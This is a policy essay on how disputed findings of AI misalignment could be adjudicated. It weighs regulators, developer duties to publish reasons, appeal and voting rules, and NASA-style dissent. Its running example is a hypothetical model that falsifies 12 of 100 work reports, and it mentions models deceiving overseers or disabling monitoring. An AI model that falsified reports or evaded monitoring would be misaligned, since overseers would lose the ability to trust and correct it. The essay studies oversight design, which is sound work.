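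The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as it would an auditor. To offset that, the FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke the verifier's licence if models it has approved turn out not to be adequately safe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A verifier that doubted that a finding was an artifact would therefore have good reason to put its doubts in writing. Reviewers in Anthropic's voluntary programme have only their reputations to encourage them to do the same.

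The standard the verifier would apply is more questionable. Under the bill, catastrophic risk is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A developer could concede that its model lies to overseers but argue that the medical research it speeds up is worth the danger. Weighing the two requires a judgement about what society should accept, which technical experts have no special claim to make.

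The bill would not directly oblige the developer to follow the verifier's recommendations, although the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. The Secretary of Commerce would have the power to stop a model. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the case to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary could then issue a 45-day provisional order, without notice if the danger left no time for it, or a 90-day final order with written findings. The developer could demand a speedy hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day.

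These arrangements are careful, but they are meant for an emergency, and most findings of misalignment would fall short of one. Twelve falsified reports, for example, do not show that a catastrophe is imminent. Under the bill, the Secretary could act only once the danger had become acute, and no other federal official could restrict the model on that ground.

None of this is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but *US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 votes in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau,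 Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The sponsors also face a dispute over state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would preserve more protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), though the full text has not followed. Under the revised version, a state might be able to require reports of deception in tests even if the federal government did not.

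### Other states and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, would have barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites this requirement with approval. A court would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable, regardless of what the developer's framework said. The final version, due to take effect in January 2027, is closer to SB 53 and relies on published frameworks and incident reports. An oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the information, and the Attorney General can sue.

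Illinois has its own frontier safety law, SB 315. Trahan's office lists it with the California and New York laws among those the federal bill was aimed at. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify developers. AB 1405, proposed the same year, would have required the state to register AI auditors and take complaints about them, while the auditors assessed the developers.

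The White House has chosen the lightest arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that asks companies to have internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A company that signed it could overrule its auditor on a disputed finding without breaking any law. The accord may help by making it more embarrassing to have no auditor, but it does not give anyone new the job of deciding disputed findings.

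### Authority, expertise and pressure

Governments have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, because most of the people a misaligned model might harm have no vote on any company's board. OpenAI has endorsed a version of this argument. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) that safety frameworks should develop "through democratic institutions". A company can easily endorse this principle for future rules, but it may be less willing to accept an order against its own model.

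A regulator can also address competition between developers, which no adjudicator inside a company can. Anthropic's firm commitments to delay depend on what its rivals are doing. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place*", Representative Brian Fitzpatrick argued that companies are asking Congress for rules because none of them wants to hold back alone. Under a rule for all developers, accepting an awkward finding would put a company at less of a disadvantage, since its rivals would have to treat similar findings the same way. Fitzpatrick added that the rules would have to be international, because China might otherwise gain what American companies gave up.

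The most common doubt about government bodies is whether they have the expertise. When California enacted SB 53, Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* questioned whether the emergency office would know what to do with a report of deceptive behaviour. The doubt is fair for that office, which ordinarily deals with fires and earthquakes, but much weaker for governments in general. The British institute has specialists who test models, the EU can appoint outside experts, and the FRONTIER Act would license them. Gottheimer makes the opposite complaint, that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the government. Clearances could matter in a dispute about a cyberattack, but they aren't needed to read 100 transcripts from a fictional software company.

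Political pressure is a more serious problem, because it would be strongest when a finding threatened an important company. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's senate that a state bill on AI transparency was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The episode concerned legislation, not a finding about a model, but an administration willing to intervene against a state bill could also pressure an agency that was about to declare a flagship American model unsafe.

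Under the FRONTIER Act, an administration could go easy on a favoured company or punish one it disliked, because the Secretary of Commerce, a member of the president's cabinet, would appoint the Under Secretary and could decide on emergency orders without the Under Secretary's agreement. The right to a hearing and to go to court would give companies some protection against punishment, but Trahan's summary of the bill describes no equivalent way for an outsider to challenge a refusal to act.

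Governments are also slow. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack, and the court will take longer still. The British institute and CAISI can work faster if they have the model before release, but the developer decides whether they get it. If an institute publishes too many unwelcome findings, a company can offer it less access next time, much as it can with METR. Compulsory access would remove that worry. A government could require developers to let its institute test a model for 30 days and still leave the release decision to the company. This modest step would give the public a second opinion that did not depend on the company's goodwill.

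### The falsified reports before a public body

If the laboratory sent its finding to the British institute, which already has the developer's model under an agreement, the institute could rerun the test with more realistic materials, probably within weeks. If the model lied just as often, the institute could publish that result, but the developer could still sell the model. In the EU, the laboratory would first have to persuade the scientific panel. The AI Office could then obtain the model without the developer's agreement, but it would need evidence that the dishonesty posed a systemic risk before issuing any order. In California, the case might fail at once if the laboratory had set out to provoke the lies.

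| Test | UK institute and CAISI | EU AI Office and Commission | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Good, if the developer agrees | Legal right to documents and the model | Reports and summaries, and more in a lawsuit |
| Competence | Strong on experiments, weaker on legal wording | Can appoint technical experts | Courts strong on wording, less so on models |
| Independence | No stake in sales, but needs developers' goodwill | No stake in sales, open to political pressure | The same |
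| Power to bind | None | Restriction, recall and fines | Penalties through the courts |
| Speed | Weeks | Several steps, little practice so far | 15 days for a report, months or years for a judgment |
| Published reasons | Reports, when it chooses to publish | Must give reasons for a binding decision | Yearly anonymised summary, public court rulings |

The British institute and the Commission have complementary strengths, but Britain is outside the EU. The institute's results have no special standing there, though they could help persuade the scientific panel. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, has a testing body and a state law on incidents, but no federal regulator that can order a rerun of the laboratory's test. Until Congress creates one, an American developer that calls the 12 reports an artifact can usually keep selling its model in the United States during the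 dispute.

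## Whether developers should have to publish their reasons for declining

An American developer that calls the 12 falsified reports an artifact does not have to tell the laboratory why. A duty to publish reasons would let the developer keep selling the model but require it to explain publicly why it does not treat the finding as a trigger. This demands much less than handing the decision to an outsider, so governments or companies could adopt it before anyone agrees on who should decide.

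### What the duty would require

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework requires developers to publish their reasons for declining, so the terms of such a duty are open. A sensible rule would cover any finding about an identified version of a model, provided the reporter supplies the transcripts and instructions needed to repeat the test. The reporter should also explain which part of the framework, or which claim in the developer's risk argument, the finding affects. Reporters should not have to prove that the model is dangerous, because that is often what the two sides dispute. The 12 falsified reports would qualify, but a screenshot of one alarming answer would not.

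A narrow duty might let only government institutes, embedded evaluators and the developer's employees file findings. A broader one would let anyone file a finding that meets the standard of evidence. The broader version seems better because the critic with the strongest evidence may be someone the developer would never have invited. But it needs a screener outside the company, since a developer could otherwise dismiss awkward findings as substandard.

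Other fields allow 56 to 90 days for a reply, which is slow for AI because a developer may release a successor model in the meantime. Thirty days seems reasonable, since Anthropic asks its outside reviewers to comment on an entire Risk Report in that time. A developer that needs longer to run an experiment could get an extension by publishing a short notice that describes the experiment and any restrictions on the model during the experiment.

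The reply itself should contain:

- which question the developer disputes: what the model did, what the behaviour shows, what the framework's wording covers, or whether the response was adequate;
- the evidence for its position, including results that count against it;
- the passage of the framework it relied on, and how it read that passage;
- any safeguard it is relying on instead;
- the evidence that would change its mind;
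- who made the decision, and when.

Somebody then has to check that the reply is complete. This takes little technical skill, and a regulator or an outside reviewer could return a reply that left out the last two items. The checker should not decide whether the reply is correct, because developers would reasonably resist a duty to explain that gave the checker a veto over their decisions.

### Four strengths

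A developer can give its reasons to a wider or narrower audience, and existing practice covers most of the range.

| Strength | Who learns the reason | Existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Private record | Staff, and perhaps later an auditor or court | OpenAI's record of SAG decisions; Anthropic's files on staff reports of noncompliance |
| Notice to a regulator | Officials | Model Reports to the EU's AI Office; summaries of internal risk assessments sent to California |
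| General public report | Everyone, on the findings the developer chooses to discuss | Anthropic's Risk Reports; OpenAI's published misalignment cases |
| Public reply to a named finding | Everyone, including whoever reported it | Occasional and voluntary |

A private record preserves the developer's reasons, but the laboratory never sees them. Anthropic's policy requires it to document each staff report of noncompliance and what the company found. If Anthropic substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it "may" tell the public. Notifying a regulator gives the reasons to someone with legal powers, but the laboratory still cannot point out mistakes in them.

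A general public report is more useful, but the developer decides which findings to discuss and in how much detail. Anthropic published its 2025 pilot report on sabotage alongside an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic said in the announcement that the team behind the report did not endorse every concern in the reviews, and that more discussion might have resolved some of the disagreements. The announcement did not list the concerns the team rejected, so a reader who found one of METR's objections convincing could not tell from it whether Anthropic had an answer.

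Developers sometimes reply publicly to named findings. Anthropic answered Apollo's advice against releasing Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card, and Sam McCandlish responded to METR's November review on the day it appeared. But these replies are voluntary, and OpenAI's record in 2026 shows that they are unreliable. OpenAI gave its critics a specific reason in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but answered Nolan's questions about the Critical level only in general terms. If companies can choose when to explain themselves, they will probably do so when they have a good answer.

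### The argument for the duty

The case for requiring a public reply to each qualifying finding has three premises:

1. Outsiders cannot test a reason that the developer has not stated.
2. A written reason constrains the developer's later decisions.
3. People can check a reasoned refusal against later events.

If a developer does not say why it rejected a laboratory's finding, the laboratory can run more tests, but it has to guess which ones. The developer might believe that the model took the scenario for fiction, that the instructions were ambiguous, or that the laboratory's grading software misread honest reports. Each explanation calls for a different test, and a laboratory that can run only one may pick the wrong experiment.

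In the second premise, "constrains" means that a published reason makes it easier to notice when the company contradicts itself, not that the reason is legally binding. OpenAI had said that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. After the Hugging Face attack, Johnston of the Midas Project could therefore ask where those safeguards were for models that seemed to have it, although the earlier reason could not make OpenAI answer him.

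Anthropic already accepts such a constraint on its safeguards. If a Risk Report describes a protective measure, the company promises either to keep its practice in line with that description or to track and report noteworthy departures. The same rule would also work for developers' replies to findings. If a developer declined to act on the 12 falsified reports because it checks every report against the agent's logs, and it later stopped checking, it would have to announce the change.

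The third premise holds only if the reason implies something that people can observe. For example, the reason "the model took the scenario for fiction" implies that the model will rarely falsify reports in work it recognises as real. If log checks later caught many such falsehoods, everyone could see that the developer had been wrong, but if a year of checks caught none, the developer would have good evidence that the laboratory's test was misleading. After 20 or 30 replies, readers could compare how often companies had been right to call a finding an artifact of the test, which would help a developer that is usually right.

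These premises justify the duty only if somebody does the checking and its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. METR, watchdog groups and journalists already check what developers publish, so the checking would probably happen. The benefits and drawbacks are harder to estimate, but there is some experience of them in other fields.

### Replies to accident investigators

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and makes safety recommendations, but cannot order anyone to follow them. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the Secretary of Transportation 90 days to answer each recommendation in writing. The Secretary must say whether they will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for anything they accept and detailed reasons for anything they refuse. The NTSB publishes both the recommendation and the answer in a free public database.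 For recommendations about airline operations, the Secretary must also send Congress a yearly report that repeats the reasons for recent refusals and explains missed deadlines.

The NTSB also grades the answers. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptably resolved and 12 as unacceptably resolved, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The resulting 90% success rate excludes recommendations that remain open because the NTSB does not accept the answer. At the end of the year, there were 197 of these addressed to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, including 60 to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and 62 to the road safety regulator. During the year, the NTSB closed 36 recommendations to the same group of agencies as acceptably resolved.

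InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* analysed the recommendations that the FAA had received since 2000. The NTSB had closed nearly 25% of them as unacceptably resolved or replaced them with new ones after a later crash. Because the figure combines these two categories, it does not show how many refusals led to deaths. But the journalists could do the analysis only because the NTSB had kept a public record, which supports the premise that publishing refusals lets outsiders check them against later events.

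A reply does not guarantee action. In January 2026 the NTSB finished its investigation of the midair collision near Washington that had killed 67 people a year earlier, and made 50 recommendations. Six months later, it complained that the country was no closer to addressing many of the serious safety gaps behind the accident.

Under the rule, as the FAA describes it, a recipient need not carry out a recommendation but must state what it is or is not doing, and why. An AI developer could do the same, though the parties are less comparable than the procedure. The NTSB has the authority of a completed federal investigation, and the Secretary does not sell a product. An AI laboratory usually has partial evidence, and the company it writes to loses money by agreeing. A developer would therefore have more reason to refuse than the Secretary does, and readers would need its reasons more.

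### Replies to coroners

Coroners in England and Wales investigate sudden and unexplained deaths. If a coroner finds circumstances that could cause more deaths, the coroner must report them to whoever has the power to act. *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision* points out that people often mistake these reports for recommendations. The coroner raises a concern, and the recipient has 56 days to describe what it will do or explain why it proposes to do nothing. A coroner's report resembles a misalignment finding more than an NTSB recommendation does, because a laboratory may be able to show that a model lies without knowing how to fix it.

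The law sets no penalty for failing to reply to a coroner. The Chief Coroner's guidance treats chasing a missing reply as beyond a coroner's powers, according to Clyde & Co's *Prevention of Future Death reports* (2026). If a reply is inadequate, the coroner can do little more than pass it to a body that might be interested, such as the recipient's regulator.

Since the end of 2024, the Chief Coroner has named the organisations that fail to reply. The Chief Coroner's Office's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) lists 25 reports with replies due in 2024, then 12, 9 and 3 for the following half-years. The first list covers almost a whole year, so the rate barely fell at first, and other causes may explain the later decline. Still, naming takes little effort, and the trend is encouraging. The lists even include the Ministry of Justice, which appeared in seven of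 the first 25 entries.

Nobody enforces the duty to reply, and it can evidently go unmet for years. Estimates of how often recipients reply vary with who counts and over what period. Clyde & Co noted that 16 of 713 reports from 2024, about 2%, still lacked at least one reply, and thought the system broadly effective. Researchers at King's College London, whose figures Patient Safety Learning relayed, looked at about 12 years of reports and found that 28% had received no reply and another 14% only partial ones. *Deaths from cardiovascular disease involving anticoagulants* covered only reports on deaths involving blood-thinning drugs, and found that National Health Service bodies had answered 60 of the 118 reports sent to them and professional bodies 4 of 21.

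The Australian state of Victoria offers better evidence on whether a duty to reply changes what organisations do. Since November 2009, public bodies that receive a coroner's recommendation have had three months to answer, and the court publishes their answers online. *What happens to coroners' recommendations for improving public health and safety?* (Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) surveyed recipients about 164 recommendations. The organisations had carried out 37% because of the coroner and rejected 27%. For the other 36%, they had already taken the recommended action for another reason, often after their own investigation.

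Organisations said that knowing they had to reply, and that the court would publish the reply, was an important reason for accepting 31 of the 60 recommendations they accepted. That suggests publicity has some influence. But a survey from before the duty found that Victorian organisations accepted or partly accepted 39% of recommendations, almost the same share as after it began. The two surveys counted acceptance differently and both relied on self-reports, so they cannot rule out a modest effect, but they give no sign of a large one.

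Developers and their critics should therefore not expect a duty to reply to transform developers' decisions. The Victorian figures do show a practical benefit. In more than a third of cases the organisation had already dealt with the problem, and the coroner's recommendation came on average almost three years after the death. An AI developer may also have fixed a fault before the laboratory reports it, and a public reply would let the laboratory check the fix. The analogy is weaker on moral pressure, because every coroner's report concerns a death, while most misalignment findings concern behaviour that has not yet harmed anyone.

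### Secrets and lawsuits

A developer may have a true reason that it cannot safely publish. The reason might reveal how the company trains its models, or enough about how a monitor works that an attacker could evade it.

This argument supports redacting parts of the reasons, but it is a poor argument for withholding them all, because the developer can almost always reveal which question it disputes without giving away a secret. Anthropic already allows itself to redact Risk Reports to protect intellectual property and public safety, among other reasons. It promises to disclose each redaction in the public version and aims to justify it briefly. Its test for excessive redaction is whether a reader of the public version could still meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. If a redacted reply to a finding failed that test, the developer could give the full text to an outside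 reviewer, who would publish an opinion on whether the hidden reason supported the refusal.

The developer should not make the final decision on redactions. The Chief Coroner decides what to remove from replies to coroners before publication, according to the Chief Coroner's Office's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths (PFD reports)*. A recipient can argue for redactions but cannot edit the published version. An equivalent official for AI would need enough technical knowledge to recognise a real secret, which is harder than removing a patient's name.

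Company lawyers will object that every reply could be used as evidence against the company. If a developer admits that its model falsifies reports but sells it anyway, a plaintiff will quote the admission. Some of that exposure is desirable, because a company should hesitate to rely on a reason it could not defend in court. But lawyers may respond by removing anything informative from the reply. A legislature could reduce that risk by providing that an honest reply is not in itself an admission of fault, while keeping penalties for statements the company knew to be false.

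Legal risk can also push recipients towards acting. Sutherland and colleagues found that organisations rated the legal implications of not acting as important for 25 of the 60 recommendations they accepted.

### Less testing and too many claims

If every finding creates work, a developer may look for fewer of them. California exempted deception in designed tests from incident reporting, and the same concern applies to a duty to publish reasons. The risk is greatest for a company's own tests, so the duty should not cover routine internal results unless an employee formally files one as a finding. Outside laboratories can test most released models as ordinary customers, so their findings are harder to prevent. They need an invitation to test unreleased models, and a duty to answer publicly could make invitations rarer. A legal right of access would solve that problem.

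The opposite worry is that developers would have to answer too many weak claims. Official investigators filter their concerns before anyone has to answer them. Coroners in England and Wales concluded about 39,000 inquests in 2024 and issued 713 reports, according to Clyde & Co, so only about 2% of inquests required a reply. A duty to answer claims from the public has no such filter, and anyone could now use one AI model to write hundreds of plausible complaints about another.

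The filing standard would remove many of these complaints, since those without a repeatable test would not qualify. A developer could also answer duplicates together and respond to a repeated claim by citing its earlier reply. If the volume were still too great, the screener could prioritize findings that a second laboratory had reproduced. That would delay some good findings, but it would be better than letting the developer choose.

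The cost of each reply should be manageable. In the Victorian survey, 71 of 90 organisations estimated that their response had cost less than 20,000 Australian dollars to prepare, and 20 of those put the cost at nothing. Only one estimate exceeded 100,000 dollars. At 20,000 dollars each, 100 replies a year would cost 2 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. The duty would not require new experiments, which would cost more. A developer could reply that it had not tested its explanation, and readers would then know how much weight to give it.

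### Formulaic answers

The most damaging objection is that companies will comply by publishing nothing of substance. Organisations' responses to coroners support this objection. *Institutional Abuse, Neglect and Harm in UK Community Mental Health Services* describes a 2023 study by Baker and colleagues of 210 responses to coroners' reports on deaths related to mental health. The study found that organisations repeatedly gave generic answers that did not address the coroner's concerns, cited existing policies that would not have prevented the deaths, or shifted the blame to someone else. King's College London's *Coroners' advice to prevent future maternal deaths ignored* (2025) reported that 29 coroners' reports on the deaths of mothers had repeatedly raised the same issues without organisations acting on them.

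Company law has the same problem. Under the British principle of "comply or explain", a listed company must follow a corporate governance code or explain why it has departed from it. Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 British companies and found that compliance had risen but that companies often gave standard, uninformative explanations for departures. A laboratory that reports a misalignment finding has even less power to demand a better explanation, because it cannot vote against directors as shareholders can.

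The comparison with governance codes is only partly discouraging. Companies answer the same questions under a code every year, so they can easily reuse last year's wording. A misalignment finding comes with transcripts from a particular model, so a stock answer would be easier to recognise. A checker could also grade replies publicly, as the NTSB does, and return incomplete ones.

The best protection is probably to require the developer to name the evidence that would change its mind. To do that, the developer has to think about the specific finding, whereas it could give a general statement of its commitment to safety in response to any finding. It could still try to evade the requirement, for example by promising to reconsider if the model caused a catastrophe, so the checker should reject any condition that nobody could observe until serious harm had occurred.

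The strongest form of the duty, a public reply to each qualifying finding, seems worth having, at least for the largest developers. The other fields give only weak evidence that it would change decisions, but better evidence that it would leave a record others could use, provided somebody outside the company checks the replies.

### Two replies to the laboratory

Suppose the developer declines to treat the 12 falsified reports as a trigger. An inadequate reply might read:

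> We thank the laboratory for its work and take all reports of unexpected behaviour seriously. Our experts reviewed the finding and concluded that it reflects the artificial test rather than the model's real-world behaviour. The model passed extensive alignment testing before release, and several layers of safeguards protect our users. We will continue to monitor the situation.

Every sentence in the reply could be true, but the reply has all three faults that Baker and colleagues found. It is so generic that the company could send the same text in answer to a finding about sabotage or blackmail. It cites testing that did not prevent the behaviour, and it blames the laboratory's test without evidence. It also contains no claim that the laboratory could test and no prediction that later events could contradict.

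An adequate reply need not be much longer. With invented results, it might read:

> We accept that the model falsified 12 of 100 reports. Our framework requires action if a model is likely to deceive its overseers in real use, and we do not think this finding shows that. We believe the model treated the company as fictional, because it remarked on the artificial setting in 10 of the 12 dishonest runs but only 9 of the 88 honest ones. When we repeated the test 200 times with records from a real software project, the model falsified one report. We have not tested tasks longer than a day. We are checking every maintenance report against the agent's logs and will announce it if we stop. We will treat the finding as requiring action if the model falsifies five or more reports in another 200 realistic runs, whether we or the laboratory conduct them, or if the checks find false claims in more than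 1% of real reports. The chief executive made this decision on 3 December.

In this reply, the company accepts what the model did but disputes what the behaviour shows. It quotes a comparison between the honest and dishonest runs that the laboratory can check against its own transcripts. It also admits a gap in the testing and describes a safeguard that it can no longer drop without anyone noticing.

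The five-report condition is a fair test for both sides. If the model's true rate of falsification in realistic settings is 0.5%, as the developer's single case in 200 suggests, fewer than 1% of repeats of the 200-run test would produce five or more false reports by chance. If the true rate is the 12% that the laboratory observed, 200 runs should produce about 24 false reports, and the developer would almost certainly have to change its mind.

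The reply could still be wrong. One false report in 200 is compatible with a true rate of almost 3%, so the log checks matter more than a reader would guess from the reply's confident tone. If the true rate were 2%, another 200 runs would probably produce fewer than the five cases the developer requires, so the laboratory might ask for a lower threshold or more runs. It might also argue that the software project's records were too easy to maintain and gave the model no reason to lie. It could test this by repeating the developer's experiment with harder tasks.

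## What should happen when adjudicators disagree

Suppose METR's embedded team concludes that the 12 falsified reports show real dishonesty, the chief executive calls them an artifact, and a government institute finds the evidence inconclusive. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's framework has a rule for this situation. The chief executive's view would usually prevail, because the company controls the model.

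A system that combined several adjudicators would have to settle four matters before any dispute began:

- who decides first;
- who may appeal, and to whom;
- whether one adjudicator can trip the trigger alone;
- what the developer may do with the model until the final ruling.

The developer will nearly always decide first, since its staff have the transcripts and can stop the model within minutes. The other choices depend on how often adjudicators make mistakes and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

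### A worked example with three adjudicators

The numbers in this example are illustrative because nobody has measured how accurate real adjudicators are. Three adjudicators each recognise real misalignment 70% of the time and raise a false alarm on 10% of findings that are artifacts. Their mistakes are independent, so one adjudicator's mistake does not make another's more likely.

If any one of the three adjudicators can trip the trigger, the system misses real misalignment only when all three miss it, which happens 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time. It therefore detects 97.3% of real cases. But it clears an artifact only when all three clear it, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. The other 27.1% of artifacts cause false alarms.

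Under majority rule, at least two of the three adjudicators must find misalignment. The panel detects real misalignment (3 × 0.7² × 0.3) + 0.7³ = 78.4% of the time and raises a false alarm (3 × 0.1² × 0.9) + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If all three must find misalignment, the detection rate falls to 0.7³ = 34.3% and the false alarm rate to 0.1³ = 0.1%.

Now suppose that 5% of findings reflect real misalignment, so that 1,000 findings include 50 real cases and 950 artifacts.

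| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Real cases caught, of 50 | False alarms, of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97.3% | 27.1% | 49 | 257 |
| Majority | 78.4% | 2.8% | 39 | 27 |
| Unanimity | 34.3% | 0.1% | 17 | 1 |
| A single adjudicator | 70% | 10% | 35 | 95 |

To compare the first two rules, let M be the cost of missing a real case and F the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per finding is:

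- any one: (0.05 × 0.027 × M) + (0.95 × 0.271 × F) = 0.00135M + 0.25745F
- majority: (0.05 × 0.216 × M) + (0.95 × 0.028 × F) = 0.0108M + 0.0266F

The any-one rule and majority rule lead to equal expected harm when 0.00945M = 0.23085F, or when M is about 24.4 times F. The any-one rule is therefore better than majority rule once a miss is more than about 24 times as harmful as a false alarm. There is little reason to require unanimity here, because majority rule is better than unanimity as soon as a miss is about 1.2 times as harmful as a false alarm.

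The break-even figure depends heavily on the share of findings that are real. If a screener removed the weak claims and 20% of the remaining findings were real, the figure would fall from 24 to about 5. Good screening therefore makes it more reasonable to let one adjudicator act alone.

The consequences of an alarm also matter. Under the any-one rule, 257 of the 306 alarms would be false, and a developer could fairly object if each one took a model off the market permanently. If an alarm only restricted the model for a few weeks, a false one would do far less harm, and a miss could easily be 24 times as harmful. A sensible system could let any one adjudicator impose a short restriction and require a majority for a lasting one.

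### How appeals change the result

A right of appeal can affect the outcome as much as a voting rule can. Suppose one adjudicator makes the first ruling and a second, equally accurate and independent, hears appeals. Suppose also that anyone who loses and is allowed to appeal does so.

If only the developer can appeal, the trigger stands only when both adjudicators uphold the finding. The system then detects 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of real misalignment, with false alarms on 1% of artifacts. If only the laboratory that reported the finding can appeal, either adjudicator can activate the trigger, so detection rises to 91% and false alarms to 19%. If both sides can appeal, the second ruling always decides, so the rates return to 70% and 10%.

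The FRONTIER Act's procedure for emergency orders appears to let only the developer appeal. A fairer system would let the laboratory, an employee or an embedded evaluator appeal against a refusal, and let the developer appeal against a trigger.

When both sides can appeal, the second adjudicator is useful only if it is more accurate than the first. It could be more accurate because it has complete transcripts, can order a new experiment, or, when the dispute is about wording, is trained in interpreting rules. A second committee that rereads the same summary mostly adds delay.

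### When adjudicators rely on the same evidence

Real adjudicators are unlikely to be independent of one another. The chief executive, the directors and an outside reviewer may all read the same draft Risk Report. If its author played down the 12 dishonest runs, they would probably all overlook those runs.

A simple way to model this is to assume that in some share of cases the shared evidence leads all three adjudicators to the same answer, right or wrong, and that in the rest they judge independently. Each adjudicator is still right as often as before.

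| Rule | Always independent (detection / false alarms) | Same answer in half of cases | Same answer in all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% / 27% | 84% / 19% | 70% / 10% |
| Majority | 78% / 3% | 74% / 6% | 70% / 10% |
| Unanimity | 34% / 0.1% | 52% / 5% | 70% / 10% |

If three adjudicators rely so heavily on the same evidence that they always reach the same verdict, the voting rule makes no difference and they are no more accurate than one adjudicator. The public might still find three approvals more reassuring than one, so shared evidence could create false confidence as well as duplicate work.

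Adding adjudicators also cannot make up for missing evidence. If the developer's file lacks the decisive transcripts in a fifth of the cases where misalignment is real, a panel of any size that sees only that file cannot reliably detect more than 80% of those cases.

At least one adjudicator therefore needs to gather evidence itself. The outside laboratory could send its 100 transcripts directly to everyone, an institute could rerun the test, and an embedded evaluator could search the company's logs for similar lies. Adjudicators should also vary their methods, because three teams that use the same AI model to grade transcripts may all repeat its errors. They should write down their conclusions before seeing each other's.

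### What happens to the model in the meantime

During the dispute, the developer can carry on as before, restrict how people use the model, or pause it.

| Interim rule | Cost if the finding is an artifact | Cost if the misalignment is real | What can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | None | Harm continues until the ruling | The developer can stop later, but some harm may be permanent |
| Restrict use | Extra checks and some lost work | Harm remains possible in uses that the restriction doesn't cover | The developer can lift the restriction in a day |
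| Pause | Lost revenue, delayed research and interrupted service | Little further harm from that model | The developer can restart the model but cannot recover the lost time |

A restriction seems the best response to the falsified reports. The developer could run the automatic log checks and keep the model away from work those checks don't cover, such as judging the safety of its successor. Most customers would notice little difference.

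Restricting a model is a poor choice when the restriction relies on a safeguard that the disputed finding calls into question. If the finding were that a model can switch off its monitoring, allowing it to work under monitoring would offer little protection, and the developer should pause the model. Continuing to use the model as before is reasonable when the alleged behaviour could do only minor, easily corrected harm.

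The rule also has to specify what happens if the adjudicator misses its deadline. If the restriction ends, the developer gains by handing over evidence slowly. If it continues indefinitely, an adjudicator could keep a model restricted without proving anything. One compromise would be a 30-day restriction that the adjudicator could extend once. Days spent waiting for evidence the developer owes would not count toward the limit.

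### NASA's separate line of appeal

NASA has more than twenty years of experience with this problem. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the accident board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded directly by NASA headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how NASA first proposed a system of specially authorised engineers, based on a US Navy safety programme, and later moved away from it. Engineers and safety staff now have their own reporting lines alongside those of project managers.

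NASA's governing directive (2023) calls the senior people in these lines "Technical Authorities", and the agency funds them separately from the programmes they oversee. Anyone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can file a Formal Dissent. The two sides write down the facts they agree on and each side's position and reasons, then present them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's Administrator. Officials who overrule a colleague or reject a dissent must explain why to the person who raised the issue and to their own superiors.

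The joint statement of facts would suit a misalignment dispute well. The laboratory and the developer could agree that the model falsified 12 of 100 reports before arguing about what this shows. NASA's procedure also gives dissenters a hearing outside the programme, but the technical and programme lines both end with the Administrator, who heads the agency and makes the final decision.

In 2006, about 20 senior NASA officials voted on whether the shuttle Discovery should fly, and two voted no, as Kestenbaum (2006) reported. The chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, feared that insulating foam would break off the fuel tank and damage the shuttle. A rule that let any one official block the launch would have stopped it, but the Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called it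 unprecedented to launch after both offices had found the risk unacceptable.

The disagreement was narrower than the vote suggests. According to a statement NASA (2006) published, the two dissenters wanted to redesign the foam parts first but believed the crew could return safely. Spaceflight Now reported that they accepted Griffin's decision because they saw a threat to the vehicle but not directly to the crew. Griffin reasoned in *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* that if foam hit the shuttle, the crew would still reach orbit, where they could attempt repairs, take shelter or wait for a rescue flight.

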